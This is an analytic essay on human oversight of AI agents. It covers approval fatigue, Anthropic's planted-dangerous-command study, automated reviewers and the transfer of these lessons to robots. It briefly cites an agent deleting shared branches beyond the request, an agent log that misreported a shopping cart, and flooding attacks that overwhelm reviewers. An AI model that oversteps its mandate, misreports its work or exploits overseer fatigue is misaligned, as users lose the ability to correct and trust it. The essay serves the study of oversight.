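Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a request to delete branches can go wrong in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent finds branches on the shared server, selects some by name and issues a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command seems to match the request, so the user has to notice which copies it will delete.

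Computer-use agents have similar controls. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time. It needs their approval for irreversible actions such as payments. Microsoft also offers businesses a separate computer-use tool that can email a reviewer a question, with details of the agent, the tool and the conversation. The reviewer may not have seen any of the agent's earlier actions.

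Users can also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python code allows almost any action, because the agent can write a Python script to delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

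### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same habit among people who get repeated prompts from coding agents.

But users may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is fine, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only those five approves 99.5%, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes them. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many commands were dangerous and whether users rejected them.

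Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that the same people can be critical when they get something worth reading. The rejection rate doesn't prove that they review plans well, because a plan contains more to disagree with and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and record who approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the command.

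Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands.

The testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

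This is strong evidence against relying on prompts, with some caveats. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and a week after publishing the result it made auto mode the default on several of its plans. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

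People also miss mistakes when they have time to examine the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and were still very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some saw that evidence but misread it, so telling them to look more carefully would not have helped much.

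The agent's own account of its work can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people using Magentic-UI. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. On a harder task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with day tickets, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

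The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it. Their accuracy did not clearly improve, though the group was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that judged the interface by its users' speed and confidence would have overestimated the benefit.

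*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing the work between person and agent, with 48 participants using an agent on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in correcting visible problematic actions to the same extent. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for a decision.

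Planning seems to reduce the agent's mistakes more reliably than it reduces the share of them that people miss, so an employer who introduces it should not expect workers to catch a larger share of those that remain.

### From approving to watching

Claude Code users who have completed more sessions approve fewer actions one by one, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Each turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically lasts about 45 seconds.

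| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newer users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety.

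This is a sensible use of attention. Looking at the agent's work every few minutes might show a user that it is solving the wrong problem, whereas clicking through 50 prompts probably teaches them little about where it is heading. The higher interruption rate also suggests that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention.

But the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before they gain experience, which would make experience seem to increase trust more than it does.

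Interviews suggest that developers rarely watch software agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers set limits for the agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely monitored it while it ran, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly treats steering an agent as part of oversight, alongside monitoring and auditing.

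To review the results, the developers in the interviews used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is right | The tests may not cover the mistake |
| Skimming summaries, explanations and results | A small error is easy to miss, and the explanation may be wrong |
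| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake, and a second agent that agrees may have made the same one |

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary response to having more work than anyone could fully check. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Neglect of low-stakes work is therefore weak evidence that developers neglect important work. But interviews can't measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through, and the hidden faults in Dissanayake's experiment were the kind that pass tests.

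### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work. Delegating the work gives them less practice at it, much as Bainbridge described in control rooms, and the volume of prompts and logs encourages quick approval.

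Approvals could also create a feedback loop. If developers treat them as a sign of success when training the next model, the training will reward the confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that a tired overseer approves. The next overseer will then find it harder to judge the agent's work.

This is a position paper with no new measurements. It combines other people's findings into an argument, and the evidence for each step differs:

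| Step in the argument | Evidence | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts wear down attention | Developers' accounts, and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment | How far attention falls when people work on their own projects |
| Relying on AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Older automation research, and studies of people who write or learn with AI | How much worse people get at catching an agent's mistakes, and how quickly |
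| Careless approvals train agents that are harder to oversee | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them | Whether the whole loop occurs in agents that people use at work |

The fall from 17% to 5% within a session could reflect fatigue, boredom or a growing expectation that the next prompt will be safe. It is not evidence of lost skill, because people don't forget how to recognise a dangerous command that quickly. A break might help with fatigue, but regaining a lost skill takes practice.

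Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors were not randomly assigned to groups, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the fall. But the study measured performance on real patients, and a similar study of developers who oversee agents would directly test whether they lose skill too.

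Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often faster than the person can follow. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The developers who plan more and approve less may already be adapting.

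They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, since agents will still fail and users will still disagree about what they want. A harder objection is that an automated reviewer can be imperfect and still be better than a tired person, and in Anthropic's test it was much better. People would still have to decide what the reviewer should block and check whether it works, but that would take different skills from approving commands.

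### Fewer prompts, earlier decisions and rotation

The best-supported remedy is to ask people for approval less often and at better-chosen moments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in this model asking too often can make the system less safe. It also warns of flooding attacks, in which an attacker triggers so many requests that the reviewer stops judging them properly.

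An automated check could select which actions a person reviews. The early version of auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's small sample. If an agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a check with those rates would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. The person would see about 48 prompts, one in six of them dangerous, instead of 10,000 prompts with one in a thousand dangerous. Wolfe's image searches showed that people find targets more easily when targets are more common. But about two dangerous actions would never reach the person.

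Software agents can also ask for approval only before irreversible steps. The blogger Changkun reports an experiment in which confirmation at such points cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results do not show how many mistakes people caught. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the type of oversight to the action, with separate rules for bank transfers and file deletions.

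Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. In a 2021 experiment on meal planning, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and they still usually changed their decisions when the robot disagreed.

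A developer can't decide in advance whether to approve a command they never imagined, but they can decide which files the agent must not touch. Software can then enforce that limit even if the developer later gets tired. The early decision is therefore more useful as a restriction on the agent than as an exercise for the developer.

Rotating overseers has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with breaks, and a fresh person might do better, since testers' performance declined during Anthropic's sessions. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so overseers would still miss most of them if rotation only restored that early performance. A new overseer also has to learn what the agent has been doing.

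Rotation may help more with monotony. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed AI conversations over three months. A filter that let them choose what to focus on made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. Neither made up for not seeing what their corrections achieved. A company could address this by telling overseers when they have prevented a mistake.

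### What carries over to robots

The tendency to approve repeated requests without reading them should carry over to robots, because it depends more on the person than on the machine. A home robot that does 20 ten-step chores a day would send 200 requests a day if it asked about every step. Its owner would reach the fiftieth request at the end of the fifth chore. The exact refusal rates won't carry over, because checking a bowl in a robot's hand is easier than checking a line of code.

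Mistakes are much harder to undo with robots than with software agents. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public programming interface were irreversible. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file or let the agent work on an isolated copy of the project, although it may be impossible to undo the damage from a leaked password or a deleted customer database. A robot can reverse some physical actions, such as moving a cup, but not an injury such as a burn.

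| | Coding agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Can usually pause between commands for hours | Can wait before lifting a pan, but not safely halfway through pouring from it |
| Interrupting | Stops the next command | May take effect only after the arm has moved further |
| Checking the result | Tests can run before anyone uses the code | The first real check may be the action itself |
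| Trying it out safely | An isolated copy can be nearly identical | A simulation leaves out much of a real home |

The case for watching and interrupting is therefore weaker for robots. A developer who interrupts a software agent a minute late usually loses a minute of work. With a robot, watching and interrupting suits slow movements and mistakes that do little harm, such as putting plates in the wrong cupboard. For pouring hot liquid, approving the step beforehand is more useful than watching it, provided that the robot rarely asks for approval and a physical limit guards against the worst mistakes.

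One advantage of robots is that many of their errors are easy to see. Dissanayake's participants readily caught visible failures, and someone in the kitchen can recognise a metal bowl without training in robotics. But the failed checks in that experiment appeared before anyone used the code, and a robot's mistake must also be visible before it causes harm, as when the metal bowl is on its way to the microwave. It is too late once milk is running into a power strip, and nobody across the room will notice that a cup holds three pills instead of one.

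Direct evidence about people approving a robot's actions is still scarce. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate for robots that blocked every high-risk request lacking approval. But a computer generated the approvals at random, so the test didn't measure whether a person would know which requests to refuse. A robot maker could measure this by copying Anthropic's method. It would occasionally change the text of an approval prompt to something dangerous, such as heating a metal bowl, prevent the robot from doing it, and count how many owners said yes.
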